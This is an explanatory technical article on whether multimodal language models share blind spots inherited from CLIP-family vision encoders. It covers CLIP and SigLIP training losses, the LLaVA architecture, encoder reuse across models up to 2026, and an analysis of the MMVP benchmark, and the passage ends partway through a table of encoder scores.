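# Shared vision-encoder blind spots across multimodal language models

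## How a multimodal model takes in an image

A multimodal language model, or multimodal model, is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Most have a separate network, the vision encoder, that turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers) for the language model. Many developers use an existing encoder from the CLIP family. CLIP is a method that OpenAI published in 2021 for training a network to match images with their captions, and the name also refers to the encoders trained with it. Because many models use the same few encoders, a weakness in one encoder could appear in products that otherwise have little in common.

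Multimodal models from different developers have failed the same simple visual tests, such as telling which way a dog faces or counting how often two lines cross. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, suggested that such errors begin in CLIP and carry over into the models built on it. In several later experiments, however, the vision encoder kept the information and the language model failed to use it. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing where a detail can be lost between the image and the answer.

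### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA, which researchers in Wisconsin and at Microsoft and Columbia released in 2023, is a convenient example because its design is simple and anyone can inspect its parameters. It is old by now, but it has the layout that *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes as typical of multimodal models: an image encoder, then a lightweight connector, then a language model.

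Suppose someone gives LLaVA-1.5, released in October 2023, a photograph of a dog and asks which way the dog is facing. The model's image encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, so software first shrinks the photograph to that size. If the original was 3,000 pixels wide, details only a few pixels across are lost before the encoder runs.

The encoder is a Vision Transformer, with 24 layers according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). It cuts the image into 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in total, each 14 by 14 pixels. A learned matrix turns each patch's pixels into a vector, and the encoder adds a code for the patch's position. The layers then use attention to add to each vector a weighted mixture of all the others. After a few layers, the vector for a patch on the dog's muzzle contains information about both the muzzle's pixels and the rest of the dog. The encoder outputs 576 patch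 tokens, one vector per patch.

The connector, a small network, then converts each patch token into a vector of the size that the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA, it was a single matrix W, applied as H = W·Z, where Z is the encoder's vectors and H is the converted ones. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer network (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). In one version, described in *X-LLaVA* (2024), the connector converts 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers. The connector handles every patch separately, so it doesn't drop or merge any.

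The converted vectors then go in front of the words of the question, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, and the language model reads the whole sequence and writes its answer one token at a time. Attention inside the language model runs only backwards, so the words of the question can draw on the image vectors but not the reverse. The encoder never receives the question either, so the 576 vectors must already contain whatever a user might ask about.

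In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the original model in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, on 595,000 images with captions. Then they trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about images. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so neither stage could teach it a detail that CLIP's training had left out. Some other models, such as LLaVA-OneVision, a later relative, fine-tune the encoder along with the rest.

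The second stage has its own weakness. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the 158,000 examples from captions and the coordinates of boxes around the objects, without giving it the pictures. If no caption mentioned which way a dog was facing, GPT-4 could not write a reliable question about it. LLaVA-1.5 added question sets from academic datasets, which may have helped. Still, a language model can lack training on a visual detail for reasons unrelated to its encoder.

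### The global embedding and the patch tokens

CLIP's encoder produces one extra vector alongside the 576 patch tokens, called the class token, which collects information from all the patches. To match an image with a caption, CLIP projects the class token into the global embedding, a single vector for the whole image, and compares it with a single vector for the caption. LLaVA passes the patch tokens to its language model but not the global embedding, so a test of CLIP's own matching evaluates a vector that LLaVA's language model never receives.

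Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, measured how much this matters. They trained two versions of LLaVA-1.5 with the same lightweight fine-tuning method, giving one the patch tokens as usual and the other only the class token. They tested both on pairs of photographs that differ in where one object is relative to another, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate.

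They scored the models by pair accuracy, the share of image pairs for which a model gets both images right. Tong and colleagues used the same rule. With two options per question, random guessing gets 25% of pairs right. A model that answers "left" to every photograph gets half the single questions right but no pairs. Some models score well below 25% because they tend to give the same answer to both images.

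The version with patch tokens reached a pair accuracy of 68.9% on telling left from right. The version with only the class token reached 8.7%, although it was correct on 44.2% of the individual images. Li and colleagues conclude that the detailed information sits in the patch tokens. The comparison is slightly confounded because using only the class token also cut the input from 576 vectors to one, and a single vector can hold less information. Still, the result shows that a failure of the global embedding is not necessarily a failure of the encoder's whole output.

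The layer that the patch tokens come from also matters. On ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science questions, the original LLaVA scored 90.92% with vectors from CLIP's second-to-last layer and 89.96% with vectors from the last. Liu and colleagues guessed that the last layer captures more of the image's global, abstract properties and the earlier one more local detail. A one-point gap on one benchmark is weak evidence for this explanation, though the explanation fits the way CLIP is trained.

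### What CLIP's training rewards

During training, CLIP receives a large batch of images and their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used batches of 32,768. For each image the method computes a similarity score s with every caption in the batch: the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which lies between −1 and 1. The loss for one image, the quantity that training pushes down, is

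−log( exp(s_own/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ) )

where s_own is the score with the image's own caption and the sum runs over all captions in the batch, its own included. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in score count. The network learns it during training, and Radford and colleagues did not let it fall below 0.01. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption across all the images, and the full loss averages the two.

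For example, a photograph might be captioned "a dog on a lawn" in a batch of 32,768 captions, with τ = 0.01. If every caption scored the same against the photograph, the loss would be log 32,768, or about 10.4. If the correct caption scores 0.30 and the others each score 0.20, the gap of 0.10 divided by τ is 10, so each wrong caption has a weight of exp(−10), or about 0.000045, relative to the correct one. The 32,767 wrong captions together have a weight of about 1.49, and the loss is log(1 + 1.49), or about 0.91. If the wrong captions each score 0.10 instead, each has a weight of only exp(−20), and the loss drops to about 0.00007.

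At that point the image can contribute almost nothing more to training, and the dog's direction has played no part in the calculation. The other captions were about cars and birthday cakes, so detecting a dog and some grass was enough to identify the right caption. An encoder that produced the same global embedding for the photograph and its mirror image would reach the same loss.

The encoder has more reason to record a detail when another caption in the batch differs on it. Suppose the dog's caption reads "a dog facing left", another image in the batch has "a dog facing right", and both captions score 0.30 with the photograph. The loss for that photograph is then log 2, about 0.69, and the encoder can reduce it only by recording the direction. If both captions also score equally with the second dog's photograph, the two photographs together add only about 0.00004 to the average loss over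 the whole batch. Such captions would have to be common, and appear in the same batches, to contribute much to the loss. If two dogs facing opposite ways have identical captions, recording the direction gains nothing, because the captions have identical vectors and no change to the encoder can separate their scores.

Training therefore puts little pressure on the encoder to keep the detail, but the detail may still survive. Each patch token starts as a transformed copy of the patch's pixels, and the layers of a Vision Transformer add to that vector instead of overwriting it, so the token can retain much that no caption required. The loss also acts directly only on the global embedding and affects the patch tokens only through the information the class token takes from them. Radford and colleagues altered their training images only by random cropping, not by mirroring, which would have taught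 the network that left and right are interchangeable. They did find CLIP weak at counting objects, so the concern that detail is lost dates back to the method's first publication.

### Why developers reuse encoders

Cost explains much of why developers reuse existing vision encoders. Radford and colleagues trained their largest Vision Transformer for 12 days on 256 V100 graphics processors, or about 3,000 processor-days. Training LLaVA-1.5 in full took about 26 hours on eight A100s, or under nine processor-days. The A100 is a faster chip, so the raw ratio of about 350 overstates the gap. Still, a university group can afford the second training run but usually not the first.

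A CLIP encoder also has the advantage that its training has already tied its vectors to words. Liu and colleagues needed only 558,000 captioned images to fit the connector of LLaVA-1.5. On MM-Vet, a test of open-ended conversation about images, switching to the 336-pixel encoder moved the score from 30.8 to 30.3, while replacing the 7-billion-parameter language model with a 13-billion-parameter one moved it from 31.1 to 36.1. A developer guided by that benchmark would have chosen to invest in the language model rather than the encoder. But MM-Vet was not built to catch errors about which way a dog faces, and a general score can rise while those errors remain.

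Besides any blind spots, reusing an existing encoder limits the resolution at which a model can process a whole image. The researchers chose 336 pixels because OpenAI had published no CLIP encoder with a higher resolution, and they had to cut larger images into tiles and encode each one separately.

### SigLIP and DINOv2

SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, keeps CLIP's material and changes the loss. In CLIP all the captions in a batch compete for each image. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, turned every combination of an image and a caption into its own yes-or-no question: do these two belong together? The loss for one combination is

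log(1 + exp(−z·(s/τ + b)))

where z is 1 for a true match and −1 for any other combination, and b is a learned offset that allows for the huge majority of non-matches. This takes less memory, and it made training cheaper: a base-sized SigLIP took five days on 32 of Google's TPUv4 chips.

The change makes less difference to blind spots than one might hope. The model can confidently reject a caption about a cake for a photograph of a dog without encoding which way the dog faces. SigLIP also shares CLIP's assumption that the caption of one image is unrelated to every other image, which Zhai and colleagues call "noisy and imperfect". Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues released a successor, *SigLIP 2*, in February 2025, and report that its new training recipe significantly improves localisation and other tasks that depend on individual parts of the picture. Both versions, along with MetaCLIP,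 DFN and EVA-CLIP, are CLIP-family encoders, meaning encoders trained to match images with captions.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues trained Meta's DINOv2 on 142 million images without captions (*DINOv2*, 2023). They used two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, with the teacher's parameters set to a running average of the student's. In one training task, the two copies receive different crops of the same image, and the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's output for the image as a whole. In the other, the student receives an image with some patches hidden and is trained to reproduce the teacher's output for those patches.

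The second exercise puts a loss directly on the patch tokens, which neither CLIP nor the original SigLIP does. Oquab and colleagues argue that captions only approximate what an image contains, so training on them limits what an encoder retains. DINOv2 trains without captions, which makes it a natural comparison for CLIP. Tong and colleagues used it to find CLIP-blind pairs, which are visibly different images with nearly the same CLIP global embedding. DINOv2 has its own bias, though, because the exercise with crops rewards the network for ignoring whatever differs between two crops of the same picture, such as how near the edge an object sits.

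### Reading information out of a frozen network

Researchers often train a linear probe to find out whether an encoder's vectors contain a given detail, such as which way a dog is facing. They freeze the encoder, run labelled images through it, and fit a simple classifier to the resulting vectors. For each vector v, the classifier computes w·v + c and predicts "left" if the result is positive and "right" if it is negative. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant c. If the probe does well on images it was not fitted to, the vectors contain the dog's direction in a form that a single weighted sum can pick out.

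Radford and colleagues used such probes on CLIP's frozen encoder. On most datasets, the probes scored 10 to 25 percentage points higher than CLIP's own method of choosing the best-matching caption, which used the same encoder. So an encoder can hold information that the standard way of using it does not extract.

A good probe result does not show that the language model can use the information, because the probe was trained on labelled examples of the question it answers. If the language model was never trained on which way dogs face, there is no particular reason to expect it to find the right weighted sum by itself. A probe can also do badly when the information is present, if it is in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

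Some tests don't require this training. In 2025, Liu and colleagues studied LLaVA-OneVision and two other models, and looked for matching points in two photographs by finding which of the language model's internal image vectors were closest together. They also found that for a third of the artistic style questions in BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, the language model contained the information it needed but still answered incorrectly. This kind of error is a readout failure.

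### Three claims that are easy to run together

The statement that multimodal models have a shared blind spot because of CLIP contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

A shared blind spot requires that models fail on the same items, which similar scores do not establish. Two models that each answer 60% of the questions correctly, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 52% of them. Error agreement measures how much more often the models are right or wrong together than their accuracies predict. Even high agreement may only mean that some photographs are blurred or some answer keys are wrong.

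Another possible explanation for shared failures is that the models use the same encoder. Anyone can check this for an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters. Developers of closed models generally do not disclose their encoders, and a closed model's failure on the same pictures as LLaVA does not prove that it contains CLIP.

The third claim is that the encoder causes the failure, which does not follow from the other two. Models with the same encoder may also have been trained on the same captions and generated questions, and that data could have caused the shared gap. A test of the cause has to change one part and keep the others fixed, either by swapping the encoder while keeping the same language model and training, or by keeping the encoder frozen and changing the part that reads its vectors.

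## Which models use the same vision encoder

The technical report of an open-weight model usually names its vision encoder, but two models that both "use SigLIP" may still have quite different encoders. The encoders may be identical, may have started out identical and then changed in training, or may share only a training method. Whether to expect the models to fail on the same images depends on which of these is true.

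### Three senses of "shared"

Two models share an encoder in the strictest sense when both contain the same frozen weights. Both developers used a published encoder without changing it, so the same image at the same resolution produces exactly the same patch tokens in both models. If the encoder produces identical output for two photographs of dogs facing opposite ways, any language model that receives only that output has no basis for answering differently about them and cannot tell which way each dog is facing.

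The two outputs are rarely equal and more often differ slightly. A connector that is a single matrix W turns this difference into W·(E(x) − E(y)). Training may make the result large in one model and leave it small in another, so sharing frozen encoder weights makes identical failures likely but does not guarantee them. If one model reliably tells the two dogs apart, the patch tokens must contain the direction, so a second model that fails on the same tokens has a readout failure.

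The 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Google's Gemma 3 use the same vision encoder, a 400-million-parameter SigLIP model that Google fine-tuned on data from visual assistant tasks and then froze (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). The encoder takes images of 896 by 896 pixels. Gemma 3 can also cut an image into crops and encode each one separately, so the three models receive the same vectors for an image only if they crop it the same way.

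Some models share a vision encoder only in a looser sense, because their developers start from the same weights and then train the encoder further on their own data. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes extensive further training of this kind. Alibaba's Qwen team started from the official SigLIP 2 checkpoints and first trained the encoder on images of varying resolution. They then froze it while they trained the connector, and afterwards trained the whole model on about 2.1 trillion tokens of text and images.

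This kind of training can change which details the encoder keeps, because the loss from a wrong answer, such as which way a dog is facing, updates the encoder's weights. Two models whose encoders start from the same weights should therefore fail on many of the same images at first, and on fewer as their training diverges. The overlap should last longest for details that neither developer's training data covers. After two trillion tokens, the starting weights alone are weak evidence of what the encoder still misses.

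Some models share a vision encoder only in the loosest sense, which is that their encoders were trained with the same method. For *PaLI-3 Vision Language Models* (2023), Google researchers used SigLIP's recipe to train an encoder of about two billion parameters, roughly five times the size of the one in Gemma 3. The two encoders have different weights, but both were trained with the same loss, which does little to make an encoder record which way a dog faces. They should therefore fail in similar ways, but not necessarily on the same photographs, because the images an encoder confuses also depend on its size, training data and random starting values.

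### From CLIP to SigLIP

Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision uses a CLIP encoder, as LLaVA-1.5 does. Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, identify the encoders of four other open models they tested. LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, uses CLIP, while LLaVA-OneVision, Hugging Face's Idefics3 and Google's PaliGemma use SigLIP. Gazak and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision's encoder separately from a published SigLIP encoder because LLaVA-OneVision's training had changed the encoder's weights.

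*VideoLLaMA 3* (2025), from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, gives one reason for the move from CLIP to SigLIP. It compares versions of the model trained with frozen CLIP, DFN and SigLIP encoders on a subset of the data. On DocVQA, which asks questions about scanned documents, SigLIP scored 31.32, CLIP 24.86 and DFN 23.09. On GQA, which asks about photographs, the three were within 1.5 points of each other. SigLIP had the highest input resolution, at 384 pixels against CLIP's 336, which may have helped with small print. But DFN had 378 pixels and still did worse than CLIP, so resolution is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

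The team chose SigLIP and then adapted it to images of varying size. They scored encoders mainly on how well they read text, so a developer who follows their comparison may get a model that reads documents better without learning whether the new encoder has the same blind spots as the old one.

SigLIP 2 has since become a common choice in research. In one ranking in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the nine best combinations of encoder and language model all use a version of SigLIP 2. Their average scores on eleven benchmarks differ by less than two points. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) also uses SigLIP 2 as its standard encoder, and describes its size, roughly 400 million parameters, as representative of recent advanced models. Models with encoders of this size don't necessarily use the same weights.

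### Encoders that developers adapt or build themselves

Alibaba designed its own vision encoder for Qwen2.5-VL, but switched to an existing encoder, SigLIP 2, for the model's successor, Qwen3-VL. *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) describes the encoder in the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL as a Transformer with 32 layers and vectors of 1,280 numbers. The 400-million-parameter SigLIP 2 has 27 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers, so the Qwen2.5-VL encoder cannot be a fine-tuned copy of it.

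Qwen3-VL also passes more of the encoder's output to the language model than LLaVA-1.5 does. It merges each 2×2 block of vectors into one, and it adds vectors from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. A detail that is weak in the encoder's final layers may therefore reach the language model from an earlier layer. A model that starts from the same SigLIP 2 weights but uses only the final layer's output could miss that detail.

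*The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) describes Llama 4's vision encoder as "based on MetaCLIP", Meta's version of CLIP. This could mean that Meta started from MetaCLIP's published weights or only that it followed the same method. Meta trained the encoder separately alongside a frozen Llama model to suit it better to the language model.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has moved away from reusing existing vision encoders. According to Chinese-language notes on *Kimi K2.5* (2026), that model's encoder, MoonViT-3D, started from the 400-million-parameter SigLIP. Moonshot trained the encoder for its next model, K3, from scratch, according to two outside summaries of its report, the *Kimi K3* research notes on Hugging Face and arxiviq's *Kimi K3*. It used next-token prediction, the method by which language models learn to predict the next piece of text.

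Moonshot switched from SigLIP to a new encoder to make training more stable, according to the Hugging Face notes. When Moonshot started from SigLIP, the encoder's gradients, which set the size of each training update, stayed larger and often spiked. The new encoder did equally well on vision tests. Both summaries are secondhand. K3 is also much larger than most open models, so a smaller developer might not get the same result.

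An encoder can also start from a language model's weights. *Penguin-VL* (2026) initialised its encoder this way and reached an average benchmark score of 34.6, against 31.3 from a random start. For *Cosmos 3* (2026), a model for robots and other physical systems, NVIDIA used a more conventional encoder that had already learned to align images with language, and trained it jointly with the rest of the model.

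### Gemma 4

Four of the five Gemma 4 models listed in Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) have a vision encoder. The encoder has 150 million parameters in E2B and E4B, and 550 million in 26B-A4B and 31B. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (Zhou, Wu and Jiang, 2026) studies whether someone with access to a model's internal image vectors could reconstruct private text from them. It describes "Gemma4" as a model without a vision encoder, which is true only of the 12B.

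Google's *Gemma 4 12B the developer guide* also calls the 12B the first model in the Gemma family without an encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) lists the 12B without an encoder and the 26B-A4B with one. Zhou and colleagues report image vectors of 3,840 numbers each. Labindex's *Gemma 4 12B* gives the same width for the 12B, so they very probably tested that model.

In the four sizes that have an encoder, it cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. The model then pools each three-by-three block of vectors into one. Each vector that reaches the language model therefore covers 48 by 48 pixels, and an image can have at most 1,120 of these pooled vectors. Google froze the encoder while training the language model.

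The technical report does not state which weights the encoders started from or how Google trained them. The larger encoder has 27 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers, the same dimensions as the SigLIP 2 encoder in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*. But it has about 550 million parameters instead of roughly 400 million, so it is not an unaltered copy. Google may have started with SigLIP 2 weights, used a similar method or only kept the same dimensions. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which produces vectors for searching text and images, takes Gemma 4's encoder and trains it further.

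The 12B processes the image much less before passing it to the language model. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes a single matrix multiplication, a positional encoding and some normalisation. The matrix converts each square of 48 by 48 pixels, which has 6,912 colour values (three per pixel), into a vector of 3,840 numbers. No attention layer mixes information between squares before they enter the language model.

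Even this step can lose information, because a matrix that reduces 6,912 numbers to 3,840 must ignore at least 3,072 independent ways in which the pixels could vary. Google trained the matrix with the rest of the model, so training could favour the patterns that help with answers, and the lost ones may not matter to a viewer. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) finds that the early-to-middle layers of the 12B's language model act as an implicit encoder, and that the model's output depends strongly on the image vectors through layer 22. A blind spot in the 12B could arise in those layers, but not from a frozen CLIP encoder, because the model has none.

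### Closed models

None of the technical reports above identifies the vision encoder in OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so it is unverified whether any of them shares an encoder with an open-weight model. They might use a CLIP-family encoder, an encoder of their own, or none at all.

The Gemma 4 team writes that its models use Gemini's tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces, but doesn't say whether they also use Gemini's vision encoder. Outside researchers can't inspect Gemini's encoder to find out. Gazak and colleagues extracted vectors from the encoders of open models, but they could test closed models only by sending questions and reading the answers. In 2023, one might have guessed that a new multimodal model contained a relative of CLIP, but Kimi K3 and Gemma 4 12B make that a weaker guess for models released in 2026.

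### Whether reuse has grown or shrunk

The table gives the publication date of each model's description. "Further training" means changes the developer made to the encoder after taking the starting weights, and a dash marks an unconfirmed point.

| Model | Developer | Date | Encoder | Starting weights | Further training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft | Oct 2023 | CLIP, 336 pixels | OpenAI CLIP | No | Liu and colleagues |
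| PaLI-3 | Google | Oct 2023 | ViT-G/14, 2B | Google's own, SigLIP method | – | *PaLI-3 Vision Language Models* |
| LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA team | Jan 2024 | CLIP | OpenAI CLIP | – | Gazak and colleagues |
| LLaVA-OneVision | ByteDance and universities | Aug 2024 | SigLIP, 400M | SigLIP | Yes | Gazak and colleagues |
| Idefics3 | Hugging Face | Aug 2024 | SigLIP | SigLIP | – | Gazak and colleagues |
| VideoLLaMA 3 | Alibaba DAMO Academy | Jan 2025 | SigLIP, 400M | SigLIP | Yes | *VideoLLaMA 3* |
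| Qwen2.5-VL | Alibaba | Feb 2025 | Own design | Own | – | Gazak and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B) | Google | Mar 2025 | SigLIP, 400M | SigLIP | Yes, then frozen | *Gemma 3 Technical Report* |
| Llama 4 | Meta | Apr 2025 | Based on MetaCLIP | MetaCLIP weights or method | Yes | Meta |
| Qwen3-VL | Alibaba | Nov 2025 | SigLIP 2, 300M or 400M | SigLIP 2 | Yes | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
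| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | Feb 2026 | MoonViT-3D | SigLIP, 400M | Yes | Notes on *Kimi K2.5* |
| Cosmos 3 | NVIDIA | Jun 2026 | Vision Transformer aligned with language | – | Yes | *Cosmos 3* |
| Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B, 26B-A4B, 31B) | Google | Jul 2026 | Vision Transformer, 150M or 550M | Not stated | Frozen in pre-training | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Gemma 4 12B | Google | Jul 2026 | None | None | None | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
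| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2026 | MoonViT-V2 | None, trained from scratch | Not applicable | *Kimi K3* notes; arxiviq |

Confirmed reuse of CLIP and SigLIP weights has declined among these entries. Four of the five from 2023 and 2024 start from CLIP or SigLIP weights. Three of the five from 2025 do, and Llama 4 may be a fourth. Of the five from 2026, only Kimi K2.5 is confirmed to do so, though Cosmos 3 and the Gemma 4 models with encoders may too.

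Reuse of unchanged weights has declined more clearly. LLaVA-1.5 is the only model in the table confirmed to use a published encoder exactly as released. In every confirmed case of reuse from 2025 onwards, the developer trained the encoder further. Identical vectors are therefore a better explanation for failures shared by the early LLaVA models than for those shared by Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5.

The table has only fifteen entries and omits InternVL, GLM, DeepSeek, Mistral and Molmo. Including them could change the proportions. The table also counts each entry once, however many people use the model or build on it. If many smaller developers adapt Qwen3-VL, descendants of SigLIP 2 could become more widely used even as the largest developers move to their own encoders.

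## Image pairs that CLIP encodes alike

In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (January 2024), Tong and colleagues searched directly for CLIP's errors by collecting CLIP-blind pairs, which are visibly different images that CLIP encodes alike. They asked multimodal models a simple question about each pair. The models did badly, and Tong and colleagues attributed the failures to the encoder. Their data support part of that explanation, but the way they chose the images makes the rest hard to judge.

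### An earlier search for confusable texts

The method came from a study of image generators, *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023). Many generators first use CLIP's text encoder to turn a written description into a vector. If "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books" get nearly the same vector, the generator has little basis for drawing them differently. The study called this "erroneous agreement" and introduced a tool, MultiMon, to find it without generating pictures.

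MultiMon compares sentences from a public collection and keeps the 150 pairs with the most similar CLIP vectors, skipping any pair that a second text model, DistilRoBERTa, also rates as close in meaning (a similarity of 0.7 or more). GPT-4 reads the pairs, describes the kinds of error they share, and writes new pairs of each kind. From two collections, GPT-4 identified 14 kinds of error, including negation, quantity words, numbers and spatial relations. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs also had very similar CLIP vectors.

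The researchers then ran 100 of these new pairs through image generators, along with 100 baseline pairs that GPT-4 had based on randomly drawn captions. They picked the generator for each pair at random from Midjourney 5.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Two of the researchers labelled the pictures without knowing which set they came from. At least one picture was wrong in 80% of the MultiMon pairs and 20% of the baseline pairs.

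The CLIP vectors helped to predict which descriptions the generator would get wrong, but that doesn't prove that CLIP caused the errors. A generator might draw negation badly with any text encoder. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt tried 27 inputs from their own figures on DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 text encoder instead of CLIP, and on DALL-E 3, whose text encoder is proprietary. About 70% failed on each. The 27 inputs were already striking examples, so the 70% can't be compared with the 80%. Still, many of the errors also occurred in a system without CLIP, and the researchers suggested that different encoders' training data may share gaps.

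### How the image search worked

Tong and colleagues took images from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics. They computed two vectors for each image, one with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 (a large Vision Transformer with 14-pixel patches) and one with a DINOv2 encoder of the same type. They kept a pair of images if its CLIP vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 and its DINOv2 vectors had one below 0.6. They used DINOv2 to confirm that the two images really differed, the same role DistilRoBERTa had in the text study.

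The term "CLIP-blind" is a little too strong for these pairs. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are still √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32, apart, so their similarity to a given caption can differ by up to that much. At CLIP's minimum temperature of 0.01, a difference of 0.05 multiplies a caption's weight by exp(5), or about 148. The global embedding could therefore still separate the two images if the remaining difference is related to the detail in question. The patch tokens that LLaVA's language model receives can also differ much more than the global embeddings do.

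### From a pair of images to a score

The researchers manually identified a visible difference in each pair and wrote questions about it with two possible answers. The resulting benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions.

Suppose a pair consists of two photographs of dogs. CLIP gives them nearly the same vector but DINOv2 does not, so the pair passes both thresholds. A researcher notices that one dog faces left and the other right, and writes the question "Is the dog facing left or right?" The model receives each photograph with the question in a separate conversation, so that its first answer cannot influence the second. If it answers "right" both times, it scores nothing for the pair.

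GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 multimodal model, made this kind of error with a photograph of a dog facing left. It answered that the dog was facing right and cited the position of the tail and the orientation of the body as evidence. Because of that answer, it failed the pair regardless of its answer about the other photograph.

Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. The models were scored on pairs of questions, so the results aren't directly comparable. The volunteers' pair accuracy would be between 91.4%, if every error fell in a different pair, and 95.7%, if errors always came two to a pair. Even the lower figure is far above the models' scores.

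### What the models scored in 2023

GPT-4V reached a pair accuracy of 38.7% (58 of 150 pairs). Google's Gemini also scored above the 25% expected from guessing. Tong and colleagues found that every other model scored below 25%, including LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Google's Bard. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7% (37 pairs). Random guessing would get 37.5 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 5.3, so LLaVA-1.5's score is about what guessing would produce. GPT-4V scored almost four standard deviations above that average.

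A model can score at chance level without guessing at random. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ESC*, tested two open-weight models on MMVP and reported accuracy by question and by pair. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered 54.67% of questions (164) and 18.67% of pairs (28) correctly. It got one answer right in another 108 pairs and none in the remaining 14. When the two images call for opposite answers, one correct answer means that the model gave the same answer to both. LLaVA-1.5 did this for 72% of the pairs.

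Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B did better, answering 69.00% of questions and 41.33% of pairs correctly. By the same arithmetic, it gave the same answer to both images in 83 pairs. It gave different answers in the other 67, and both were right in 62 of those. Most of its errors therefore came from giving the same answer to both images rather than from mixing the two up.

Nearly identical vectors from the encoder would produce this pattern, but so would a readout failure, and MMVP scores cannot separate the two.

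Tong and colleagues also tried to rule out the language model as the source of GPT-4V's errors. Swapping the order of the two options changed its score from 38.7% to 40.3%, and replacing the labels (a) and (b) with (1) and (2) gave a score of 37.3%. They took this as evidence that the vision encoder causes the errors. But the test only shows that the errors do not come from a preference for the first option or for a certain label. A language model that could not use the relevant part of its image vectors would also give the same wrong answer in either order. And OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4V's encoder, so the result is not evidence of a flaw in CLIP specifically.

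### Nine patterns and ten encoders

The researchers gave GPT-4 the questions and answer options for the pairs, asked it to find general patterns, and settled on nine. They then built a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, to test CLIP-family encoders without a language model. It has 15 pairs for each pattern, or 135 in all. Most come from MMVP, with short descriptions in place of questions, and the researchers added a few for patterns that had fewer than 15.

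In MMVP-VLM, an encoder receives two images and two descriptions, such as "a dog facing left" and "a dog facing right", and must match each image to its description. It gets credit for the pair only if both matches are correct. The table shows the result for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels, along with the best and average results across the ten encoders tested.

| Pattern | What the questions ask about | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | Best of ten | Average of ten |
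|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | Which way something faces or moves | 13.3% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| Presence of specific features | Whether something is in the image | 13.3% | 26.7% | 19.3% |
| State and condition | Whether a flag is blowing or the ground is wet | 20.0% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Quantity and count | How many objects or features there are | 20.0% | 40.0% | 22.7% |
| Positional and relational context | Where things are relative to each other | 13.3% | 33.3% | 18.7% |
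| Colour and appearance | What colour something is | 53.3% | 66.7% | 57.3% |
| Structural and physical characteristics | How an object is built | 20.0% | 46.7% | 30.0% |
| Text | Words or symbols in the image | 6.7% | 26.7% | 14.7% |
| Viewpoint and perspective | Where the photograph was taken from | 13.3% | 53.3% | 34.7% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that larger networks and more training data help with only two of the nine patterns, colour and state. The other seven remained a problem for every encoder.

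Orientation and text fit that description well, since no encoder got more than four of the 15 pairs right in either category. Viewpoint fits it less well, because OpenAI's encoder matched two pairs and the best encoders matched eight. That is a bigger gain than for colour, where the numbers were eight and ten. The division into two and seven depends on counting about half right as unsolved, which is reasonable for questions that people find easy.

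Each pattern is also tested on only 15 pairs, so one pair changes its score by 6.67 percentage points. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) cautions against interpreting scores for single patterns for this reason. Averages over all 135 pairs are more stable.

| Encoder | Input size | Parameters, with text encoder | ImageNet accuracy | MMVP-VLM average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
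| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 224 | 0.43B | 75.5% | 19.3% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 336 | 0.43B | 76.6% | 20.0% |
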